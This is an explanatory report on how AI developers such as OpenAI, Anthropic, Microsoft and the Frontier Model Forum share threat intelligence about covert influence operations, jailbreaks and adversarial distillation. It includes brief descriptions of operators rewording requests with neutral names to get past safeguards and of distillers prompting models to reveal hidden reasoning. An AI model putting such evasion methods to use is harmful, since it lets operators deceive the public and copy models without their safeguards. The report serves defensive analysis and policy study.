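- **Nio Thinker** had begun publishing in October 2023 and catered to liberals. Microsoft quoted some of its more distinctive insults, including a description of Donald Trump as a "raving mad litigiosaur".
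- **Savannah Time** claimed to be a trusted source of conservative news in the city of Savannah.

Microsoft gave no email addresses, IP addresses or social media accounts for the network, but it did name the sites. Their articles were hundreds of words each, and a developer can compare published text with what its models have generated. OpenAI has not explained how it searched, though this would be the obvious method. Microsoft had also given OpenAI a reason to search by reporting that the operators were probably using AI tools to rephrase stolen stories. It based this conclusion on the sites' source code and articles, and did not identify the tools.

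OpenAI found the accounts within a week of Microsoft's publication and announced the ban on 16 August. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), the operators had used ChatGPT to write articles for five websites and short comments in English and Spanish for a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. Some of the X accounts posed as progressives and others as conservatives, so one post carried the hashtag #DumpKamala and another #DumpTrump. The operators produced some comments by asking ChatGPT to rewrite other people's posts. They also posted about beauty and fashion, perhaps to make the accounts look real.

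The five websites included the three Microsoft had named and two others, Teorator and Westland Sun. Microsoft had counted four sites in the network, so OpenAI had found at least one outside that count, although it may have belonged to the larger campaign.

OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Two. Most of the social media posts OpenAI identified got few or no likes, shares or comments, and it found no sign of people sharing the articles on social media. Microsoft had also seen no significant promotion of the sites there. Others could check the domains OpenAI listed, but OpenAI did not list the X accounts, which made its judgement of their reach harder to check.

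### What the sharing achieved

OpenAI's October report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), labelled the case "Detected following public reporting", so OpenAI clearly learned something from Microsoft. OpenAI then added information that Microsoft could not have got from the websites. The same set of ChatGPT accounts had produced both the articles and the comments, so OpenAI could connect the sites to the social media accounts for the first time.

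OpenAI passed its findings to other companies, government and political campaigns. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account, which was posing as a supporter of Scottish independence, belonged to an Iranian network Meta had already disrupted. OpenAI dated that disruption to December 2022, although the Meta report it linked to is from December 2021.

The recipients of the information also acted. OpenAI banned the accounts within a week of Microsoft's report, and by October X had suspended the accounts whose election posts OpenAI reproduced. OpenAI did not say whether its information had prompted the suspensions, and X might have found the accounts itself.

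The lasting effect is less certain, because the operators came back. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a second set of accounts, which OpenAI had banned by June 2025. Their users asked in Persian for about a dozen tweets at a time, in English or Spanish. The tweets appeared on social media accounts posing as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. Each tweet typically got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

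The new accounts generated public comments only for X, while the old ones had also served Instagram and the websites. The ban may have reduced the operation, but OpenAI thought the operators were trying harder to separate different kinds of work, which would make it harder to connect them again. The operators may also have been writing website articles with another company's model, which OpenAI could not see. OpenAI lowered its rating to Category One, but this is weak evidence that the ban worked, since the category depends partly on the number of platforms and the earlier posts had hardly any audience either.

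The operators also knew about Microsoft's report, which came out a week before the ban. One of them asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI did not find the article online. A more careful operator might have taken the report as a warning and switched to another model.

Another case in the October report gives better evidence that combining a ban with information sharing can hinder an operation. An unrelated network, probably with hundreds of accounts on Facebook and X, had relied on OpenAI's models to argue with real people. After OpenAI banned the network's operators and informed other companies, the accounts OpenAI had identified stopped posting for "many weeks". OpenAI took this as a sign that operators who depend on an AI model are easier to disrupt. Action by the platforms might also explain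 the silence.

### Why this was an easy case

Microsoft had strong reasons to help OpenAI in 2024. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its biggest investor, with a reported $13 billion in the company. It also sold access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service and built them into its products, so misuse of the models could embarrass both companies.

Microsoft and OpenAI were also already competitors. At the end of July 2024, less than two weeks before the Storm-2035 report, Microsoft added OpenAI to the list of competitors in its annual report, alongside Google, Amazon and Meta. It named AI products, search and news advertising as areas of competition, according to NBC New York. Earlier that month, Microsoft had given up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board. An OpenAI spokesperson said the relationship had not changed and that both sides had always expected to compete. The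 case shows that information from a listed competitor can help, but Microsoft owned a large part of OpenAI, and few competitors have such a stake in the company they are helping.

Microsoft also had a team, the Threat Analysis Center, that looked for covert influence operations. The team had followed Iranian activity through several US elections and could recognise a fake news site without seeing the prompts used to create it. A developer without such a team has much less intelligence to share beyond what it learns from the use of its own models.

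OpenAI needed only Microsoft's public report, so Microsoft did not have to disclose a customer's data, rely on OpenAI to keep a secret or choose which rivals to inform. Google or Anthropic could have searched for the same three websites on the same day. OpenAI credited only Microsoft's published information, so it is unclear whether Microsoft also sent a private warning. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether competitors will trust each other with confidential leads, as OpenAI and Anthropic later did over activity in Kenya without financial ties like those between Microsoft and OpenAI.

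### The relationship since 2024

Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their partnership. Under an agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April 2026, OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider, though Microsoft remains its primary one. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that by June Microsoft was developing its own advanced models and was free to compete directly with OpenAI.

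Microsoft kept a 27 per cent stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Bishop (2026), citing Microsoft's quarterly filing, reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026. That was about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it earned from Xbox. Microsoft therefore has a financial reason to warn OpenAI about an operator. But an operator who loses a ChatGPT account might now move to one of Microsoft's own models, and Microsoft would then need a warning from OpenAI.

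## The 2024 election accord and other public promises to share

On 16 February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord on AI and elections at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of politicians and defence officials. Two days earlier, Microsoft had promised to warn other AI providers about hostile groups on their services. The signatories, listed by GCC Business News, included six large AI developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), social media companies such as TikTok, Snap and X, and smaller firms such as ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. Many signatories had no financial stake in one another, so the accord could have brought companies that were simply rivals into the exchange that Microsoft and OpenAI had just begun, but its wording was too narrow and too loose to do much of that.

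### What the Munich accord covered

The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that either fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key people, or mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. It leaves out text, which is most of what the operators in OpenAI's 2024 cases produced. The Storm-2035 network's articles and comments therefore fell outside the accord, although OpenAI and Microsoft had both signed it.

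The definition also depends on the content, not on who is behind it. It would cover a candidate's own campaign passing off a fake video of a rival as real, but not a foreign network posting written arguments under fake American identities. The accord excludes models meant mainly for research or for business customers.

Most of the eight commitments concern what each company does with its own products, such as assessing its models for risks, labelling AI-generated images and publishing its policies. Under the fifth, signatories would share best practices with each other and would be "exploring pathways to share best-in-class tools and/or technical signals" in response to incidents. A technical signal could be a digital fingerprint of a fake video, which another company could search for like any other indicator. But a company could claim to have explored a pathway by discussing how to share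 such signals, even if it never shared any. The accord set up no channel for signals, named no contacts, set no deadline and did not require anyone to report what they had shared.

Another commitment, on detection, suggests that platforms could read labels that AI developers attach to files. This would pass information between companies without anyone sending a tip. However, a label that identifies the model doesn't show which customer used it, so it is little help in finding an operator's other accounts.

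The commitments ran "through 2024". By its own terms, then, the accord ended almost two years before the US midterms of November 2026.

PBS reported that the accord's vagueness and lack of binding requirements had probably helped persuade such different companies to sign. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told PBS that the companies deserved credit and had "a vested interest" in preventing their tools from being used to interfere in elections, but that the language was weaker than one might have expected. The Brennan Center called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

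### What the signatories reported

Three months after the signing, policymakers and researchers warned that they had not seen enough concrete action, according to CyberScoop. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories that May to ask what they had done. Progress updates appeared on the accord's website in September, and in December the Brennan Center asked all the signatories, by then 27, for more information.

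The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compares the companies' answers. About 85 per cent of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half contributed to the website or replied to the Brennan Center. Across these three opportunities to respond, companies addressed 66 per cent of the commitments on average. Only six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

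The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed whether each company had met each commitment, partly met it, or failed to report any progress. It accepted the companies' claims as true and checked how specific and complete they were. It treated "by sharing best practices" as binding language that deserves closer scrutiny, but the best possible rating was still "commitment met per self-report".

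When asked about cooperation, companies tended to name organisations. Stability AI, which makes image generators, cited its membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes labels showing where digital content came from, but described no concrete contribution. In a reply that the Brennan Center (2025) published, Amazon mentioned two industry bodies and a CISA initiative to find ways to improve information sharing, but no incident in which it had warned another company or received a warning. TikTok made a more relevant promise. Just Security reported that the company planned to introduce reports on covert influence operations to share with the tech industry.

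These results are better evidence of whether companies reported than of whether they shared intelligence. Companies that submitted no report accounted for about two thirds of the "not met" ratings, and a company can exchange leads without telling a senator or a think tank. The Storm-2035 case does not suggest that the accord made a difference either, since Microsoft had promised to help other AI providers before it signed the accord in Munich.

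### The 2023 White House commitments

The Biden administration had obtained a broader promise seven months before Munich. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The second was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about trust and safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

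"Trust and safety" is what the industry calls work against abuse of a service, so an influence operation fits this commitment much better than it fits the Munich accord, even if it produces only text. An operator who rewords a request after a refusal is also trying to get around a safeguard. But the commitments were written for future models. The July version applied to models more powerful than those then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the September version to models more powerful than the company's own best. Strictly read, neither covered an operator who used an older model to translate propaganda.

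In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the commitments. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest. They counted only documents that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, so a zero could mean either that a company had done nothing or that the researchers had found no public evidence of what it did.

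The average company scored 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Four of the indicators concerned information sharing:

| What a company had to show | Companies that got the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It shares non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with government | 2 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| It belongs to a forum for developing shared standards and best practices | 16 |
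| It belongs to a restricted forum that shares information about risks | 7 |

Amazon and Anthropic both got the point in the first row because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association through which members can exchange information. They got the point in the last row for the same membership. Neither point required evidence that the company had ever sent a rival a tip, so the first row doesn't show whether competitors were actually sharing.

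The study could also miss sharing that happened. Private tips usually stay private, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not have the authority to disclose what it has shared with others. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about activity in Kenya is public because Anthropic chose to mention it. The researchers also gave no credit for information that was already public, so they rejected Meta's claim that it had fulfilled the commitment by publishing material about its models. That rule is sensible for most purposes, but it would also exclude Microsoft's report on Storm-2035, which helped a competitor more than most private meetings probably do.

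The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest overall scores, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Companies could earn only about two of the 30 points for membership itself, so those points don't explain most of the gap. The members are also among the largest AI developers and have more staff to write the documents the scores depend on. Since nobody scored the companies before they made the commitments, the gap can't show that the promises or the forum changed their behaviour.

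Google's own account of this commitment contained little about threats. In January 2025 it told the Brennan Center that it had contributed to a government research programme, signed another set of safety commitments in Seoul, and helped with deployment guidance, a safety benchmark and a contest to find harmful images that safeguards miss. Google did not say whether its investigators were also exchanging leads with rivals. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* had asked the seven original signatories similar questions in 2024 and received six replies. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her review, Heikkilä found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on testing models and watermarking their output.

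### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterms, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Microsoft, which had supplied the lead on Storm-2035, did not sign.

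webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its terms in detail. Each company is to put controls on its models, appoint an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices.

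None of the reported terms requires a developer to tell another about a threat. The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That principle addresses faults in a company's own model, but not an operator who moves from one company's models to another's. The meetings could let investigators talk, although their stated subject is standards rather than specific cases.

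Influence operations don't appear in the reported terms either. The controls are to cover "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Because the word "like" makes the list open-ended, a company could choose to include covert propaganda. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, linked the passage on hacking to recent incidents in which the companies' own models had broken into other people's systems, which is a different problem from customers using a model to deceive the public.

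Unlike the earlier promises, the accord has deadlines. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies are to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. LaCasse also describes the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed in Britain in December 2026. The reported principles cover honesty, human control and the environment, among other subjects, and it is unclear whether they bind anyone.

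### Whether such promises are worth having

The best argument for these promises is that they introduce people at rival companies to each other and give outsiders specific commitments to ask about. The social media companies' meetings with US officials were unproductive at first but became routine within two years. Investigators who have met their counterparts at rival companies know whom to call. Warner could ask more than 20 companies about their election work because they had signed a public accord, and most of them answered. A stricter accord might have attracted only companies already willing to share.

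Critics reply that a company gets credit on the day it signs, whatever it does afterwards. The Brennan Center made this complaint about the Munich accord, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create an illusion of significant action. On sharing between competitors, the critics have the stronger case so far. The Brennan Center's assessment describes no operation that one signatory found because another alerted it under the accord. There may have been such cases, but the signatories had no duty to disclose them, and the promises were loose enough that companies could keep them without producing one.

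A voluntary promise can be specific. In February 2024, Microsoft pledged to send warnings and specified when it would send them, to whom and with what data. A provider that received a warning could compare it with the pledge, but outsiders could not, because Microsoft did not promise to report how many warnings it sent.

Both assessments propose ways to close that gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done on each promise. The Brennan Center wants signatories to pay into a common fund for independent audits. An auditor could count the tips a company had sent and received, and how many had led to a ban, without revealing a customer's name or a detection method. Six developers are due to have outside auditors or evaluators by the end of December 2026, but under the reported terms of the White House accord,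 these reviewers are to examine each company's controls on its own models.

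## The Frontier Model Forum agreement and what it leaves out

In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement that lists the kinds of information they may exchange and what a recipient may do with it. Forum members had the highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study. The agreement is more specific than anything companies had promised in Munich or at the White House, but it mainly concerns weapons, hacking and attacks on the models, so an operator who opens an ordinary account and asks for forty political comments appears to fall outside it.

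### How the agreement works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and the Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it is a non-profit that does not lobby. Its members fund it through fees and their representatives make up its board, so it is not an independent watchdog. It develops best practices, supports research on AI safety, and helps companies, governments and researchers share information.

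The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the Forum spent about a year with members' experts and lawyers, deciding what the companies could exchange and what legal protections they needed. Sharing is voluntary, and at first only members could take part. What they share must fit one of three categories:

| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
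|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions | Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them | Potential threat actors, methods of attack and cyber-threat indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy |

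The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing safer models, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems. All nine are for safety and security, so a company that learned something about a rival's customers could not use it to win them over.

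### Whether an influence operation fits

If Anthropic had wanted to use the agreement to warn Google about the Bangladeshi operator's fixed batches of headlines, stories and image prompts, Google could have searched for the same pattern. But the warning would not have fit neatly into any of the agreement's three categories.

The batches did not reveal a flaw in Claude. "Threats" seems a closer fit, since the examples include threat actors, but the Forum means threats to the models, and this operator was trying to deceive readers. "Capabilities of concern" covers what a model can do, regardless of who uses it, and less advanced models can also invent a news story.

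A member could argue for a broader reading. The Forum introduces each set of examples with "may include", so other things could qualify. An operator who comes back after a ban arguably has unauthorised access to the model. The Forum also can't mean its definition of threats entirely literally, because that would exclude a hacker who uses Claude to break into somebody else's network, and the Forum intends the agreement to help manage "advanced cyber threats".

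Part of an influence operation may qualify for sharing under the agreement even if the rest does not. For example, Anthropic could report how the operator in Bangui disguised political criteria with neutral names, since that was a way around a safeguard. Other developers would then know what kind of rewording to look for, but not necessarily who was behind the operation.

The agreement's permitted uses suit influence operations better than its categories of shareable information do. The uses include "threat actor profiling" and improving systems that detect potential misuse, which is roughly what an investigator at Google would do with the Bangladeshi batches. A recipient could therefore make good use of such a lead if the sender had a category to share it under.

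The nine uses do not include passing information on to a platform. Telegram and X are not members, so a lead would have to reach them some other way. Meta is a member and runs platforms, but it might still have to ask whether removing fake Instagram accounts counts as making AI models safer.

The 2025 announcement does mention one way findings about influence operations may have reached other members. The Forum had "explored preliminary briefings" on lessons from members' publications, including OpenAI's threat reports, and helped notify researchers at the other companies. OpenAI's reports cover influence operations as well as hacking and scams. A briefing can direct an investigator to the relevant page of a long report, and if the information is already public, it is legally simpler than a private tip.

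However, the Forum did not identify the lessons, and they may all have been about hacking. It also did not report whether anyone searched for an operator as a result. Its 2026 descriptions of the agreement do not mention these briefings, so it is unclear whether they became a regular practice.

### What the members have exchanged

In February 2026, almost a year after the announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use prompts", which are requests about biology or hacking that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

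Investigators of influence operations face a similar problem with ambiguous requests for translations and articles. A shared dataset of known operators' requests, with personal details removed, could help them compare behavioural signatures. Nothing in the update suggests that members have made one.

The update leaves out how many items members exchanged, who contributed them and how long the items took to reach the other companies. In May, the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether recipients learned something new and acted on it, or whether any attacker was hindered or just moved to another model.

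Some of this secrecy is sensible. A public list of working jailbreaks would help the people the Forum is trying to stop, and companies may share less if they expect the press to report their weaknesses. But the Forum could still publish the number of leads and the typical delay, which would give outsiders more information than the update does.

### Why the Forum keeps the scope narrow

The Forum defends the narrow scope on practical grounds. It wants to connect the teams that work directly on a particular risk, so that each receives information it can use. It argues that with a vague mandate, companies may flood each other with low-value material, while important information reaches nobody because nobody is responsible for receiving it. Companies will also share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage.

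The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, made a similar case to Congress in June 2026. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he recommended that channels for sharing information about advanced AI focus on "signal rather than volume". He also advised policymakers to improve existing channels instead of creating entirely new ones, because building on trusted relationships is faster.

Focusing on a few risks can produce useful tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common method for deciding which jailbreaks are most dangerous, so that companies can fix those first. The method combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. A similar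 test would be useful for the Breakout Scale, since OpenAI and Anthropic apply it slightly differently.

There are good reasons to treat influence operations separately. They are older than today's AI models, and the people who investigate them often need language skills and regional knowledge that bioweapons specialists do not. Most of the operations described so far reached few people, well short of the "large-scale harm" that the Forum wants to prevent. If six of the largest AI companies jointly decided whose political writing was suspicious, they might also be accused of censorship, as US officials were in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

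But the Forum's own reasoning, that important information gets lost when nobody is responsible for receiving it, applies to a tip about a fake newspaper as much as to one about a jailbreak. An investigator at Anthropic may know a counterpart at OpenAI and write to them directly. That works until one of them changes jobs, and it is less help to an investigator at Amazon who has never met either of them.

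Companies can still exchange such tips outside the agreement, but may lack the legal protections that took the Forum a year to arrange. The Forum says its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts some cooperation between competitors. Without these protections, a company's lawyers may be less comfortable with direct messages to another developer about a customer.

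Meserole's advice to build on existing channels makes the omission more important. If policymakers rely on the Forum to connect developers now that federal agencies pass on fewer leads, its categories will influence which threats the developers hear about. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026. Judging by their titles, five of the briefs are about biological risks, and none of the 23 appears to be about influence operations.

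### Sharing information about distillation

In 2026, members reportedly began using the Forum against customers who copy their models through distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher", so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities at a much lower cost. Companies often distill their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls distillation "adversarial" when it is done by malicious actors, who often gain access covertly and break the developer's terms of use.

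Distillers particularly want a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from users, but a distiller can ask the model to explain how it solved a difficult science problem and collect many such explanations as training data. Other distillers ask the model to criticise a draft chain of reasoning or explain how it would grade an answer. Students and honest researchers could make the same requests, and the Forum acknowledges that this makes distillers hard to detect.

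Investigators of influence operations have the same difficulty with single requests. Distillers may also spread their requests over many accounts, so one developer's findings can help another. The think tank IAPS notes in *AI Distillation Attacks* that Anthropic and OpenAI both identified the Chinese company DeepSeek as a distiller of leading models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), published on 6 April, reported this, citing people familiar with the matter, and described the collaboration between these rivals as "rare". The report followed several public warnings. OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee about Chinese competition on 12 February, Google published a report on distillation the same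 day, and Anthropic and the Forum followed on 23 February.

Bloomberg did not say whether the companies were using the March 2025 agreement. If they were, "threats" seems the closest category, because a distiller may have obtained access covertly and may manipulate the model into revealing its hidden reasoning. A banned operator who returns to ChatGPT using a foreign phone number also gains access covertly, but the distiller takes something valuable from the developer, while the influence operator mainly harms other people.

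It is reasonable to suspect that the companies cooperated to protect their revenue. A competitor that copies a model's abilities cheaply can sell a similar product for less, whereas an influence operator pays for access or, at worst, embarrasses the company. Bloomberg described the companies' aim as stopping Chinese competitors from gaining an edge in the global AI race. The Forum's brief treats distillation entirely as a safety and security problem and does not discuss lost sales.

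But the safety argument has substance. A distilled model can inherit the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and Meserole warned Congress that anyone can misuse such a model once its developer releases it openly. The warning was about cyberattacks, but it also applies to propaganda. An operator who downloads a capable open-weight model no longer has to worry about refusals or bans, and no developer can see what the operator writes.

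The companies may have had political reasons too. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai observed that the announcement of the distillation threat also argued for US export controls on AI chips to China. A common front against Chinese copying could strengthen that case in Washington. A simpler explanation for the difference in treatment is that a developer can block a distiller without deciding whether somebody's political opinions are sincere.

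The episode is therefore weak evidence about motives, but better evidence of what competitors can do. They reportedly used an existing organisation to exchange information about customers whose individual requests looked legitimate. They started doing so despite unresolved legal doubts, which may have limited what they exchanged. Two months after Bloomberg's report, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and noted that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable".

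It is unknown whether the exchange stopped any distillers. IAPS considers the industry's defences necessary but insufficient and wants the government to step in. Martindale (2026) reported in September, in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, that concern was still growing. Direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but a distiller can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to detect. Even a successful ban may therefore only lead distillers to buy conversations instead.

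### Developers outside the Forum

The Forum's members include the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but operators have many alternatives. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is not a member. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) refers to the Forum's best practices, but anyone can read those the Forum publishes, while only participants receive the private leads. xAI's absence matters more than most other developers' because its founder, Elon Musk, also controls X, where many of the operations described so far posted their material.

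DeepSeek is also not a member of the Forum, and members that accuse it of copying their models are unlikely to want it to join. Even if it joined, it could not ban an operator who had downloaded one of its open-weight models and was running it privately.

Other companies may never qualify for membership, because the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model widely deployed for at least a year. A company that makes only synthetic voices or images would not meet that definition, even though influence operations use such tools. If the Bangladeshi operator took the 1,500 image prompts to a specialist image generator, the company with the rest of the evidence would be ineligible to join. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also asks applicants for a record of commitment to safety and a willingness to contribute, which could exclude the developers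 that most need help finding abuse.

The Forum has said it wants to extend the arrangement to non-members. In February 2026 it planned to "pilot voluntary information-sharing" with them, starting with other developers of advanced models. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement, and in June Meserole listed the same six members. When it introduced its jailbreak ratings that autumn, it quoted executives from five members (all except Meta) and invited outsiders to comment until 21 December. By late November 2026 it had not announced a new member or the start of the pilot, though it could have begun a small trial without publicity.

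The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that these three Forum members hoped to launch a separate safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, its standards would cover testing before release, the reporting of safety incidents and the certification of outside auditors. The reported plans do not include a channel for sharing leads about customers, so an investigator with evidence of an influence operation would still have to contact other developers directly or publish the evidence.

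## The Kenya case: a tip from OpenAI to Anthropic

OpenAI has tipped off Anthropic about a suspected influence operator at least once. It warned Anthropic that somebody it had banned was using its models again, and Anthropic then found an operator in Kenya who had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50. Anthropic banned the operator and credited OpenAI in its September 2026 report. Because the two companies are simply rivals, the case is better evidence than Storm-2035 that competitors will share private leads. But the operation was small, and neither company has said much about the tip.

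### What the operator did

Anthropic calls the operation GTG-54004. The operator gave Claude prepared topics, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into 50 posts of a set length. The operator instructed Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people rather than a coordinated campaign. In several sessions, the operator also had Claude add a button that copied all the posts at once.

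Many of the posts praised Opiyo Wandayi, Kenya's energy minister, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. They carried the hashtags #PowerReliefKE and #PoweringTheNewKenya. Others claimed the United Opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 general election and targeted former president Uhuru Kenyatta and former deputy president Rigathi Gachagua. Anthropic treated the posts as an influence operation because one operator had produced them for a network of fake accounts.

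The operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise Kenyan shops under the names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer". In one case Claude rewrote a promotional message as a series of natural-looking tweets with a link in every fifth one. Anthropic built detection rules around the operator's habits, but a rule based only on batch size and format would catch the shop advertising as well as the political posts, so an investigator would still have to read them to tell them apart.

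Anthropic wrote that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to push a message. Earlier research supports this. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) describes X accounts that attacked people protesting a finance bill and promoted President William Ruto. That campaign also appeared to involve a marketing firm that employs influencers, though nothing connects the firm to the operator Anthropic banned.

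In June 2025, OpenAI described a similar business in the Philippines. Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company, used ChatGPT to write thousands of short comments, most of which praised President Bongbong Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte. It also used ChatGPT for ordinary marketing and for sales pitches about the covert campaign. OpenAI named the company, but Anthropic did not learn who the Kenyan operator was.

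### Who was behind it

Anthropic found no evidence that Kenya's government was involved and thought the operation was probably entirely domestic. It judged from the tone and hashtags that the operator was "plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition". Anthropic also said it had removed "the organization behind" the account, although it had not identified the organisation responsible. It may have meant the organisation registered with Claude, not a real-world company or party.

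Kenyan readers got two different accounts of the case. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a story from the Nairobi broadcaster Capital FM, reported the lack of evidence against the government and mentioned OpenAI's tip. On the same day, Bwire's *How Opiyo Wandayi Turned Claude AI Into a Political Megaphone* (2026) attributed the campaign to the minister personally, which Anthropic's findings do not support. A campaign praising a minister could be paid for by the minister, a party or a businessperson, or run by someone hoping to be hired later.

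Two weeks after this coverage, Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic on cooperation in responsible AI and research (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). A company about to sign an agreement with a government has a reason to be careful about accusing it. There is no sign that this influenced the attribution, and Anthropic did publish its suspicion about the ruling coalition.

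### What the companies have not disclosed

Anthropic says only that OpenAI shared the tip and that it concerned "recidivist activity on their platform". The word "recidivist" implies that OpenAI had banned the operator at least once and then recognised it under a new account. In the Philippine case, OpenAI wrote that it had used technical and behavioural indicators to recognise several attempts to return. If OpenAI had a similar history with the Kenyan operator, it could have told Anthropic much more than one account name.

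OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account of this operator. Its February and June 2025 reports contain no Kenyan case. The "No Bell" operation reached Kenya, where a Facebook page posing as a news outlet published some of its material, according to UNITED24 Media. But OpenAI traced "No Bell" to a user who was probably Russian, so it is almost certainly a different operation.

The tip could have contained an email address, a description of the 50-post batches, or just a warning that somebody was faking grassroots support in Kenya. Anthropic could have searched for an address or a batch pattern, but with only a general warning it would have had to do most of the investigation itself.

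Anthropic wrote that it had investigated "suspected coordinated inauthentic behavior in Kenya", which sounds most like OpenAI's tip was a general warning. But Anthropic might have used that wording to avoid disclosing an email address. It also did not say outright that the person it banned was the one OpenAI had caught. They are probably the same person, but the tip could have led Anthropic to someone else, such as a colleague at the same agency.

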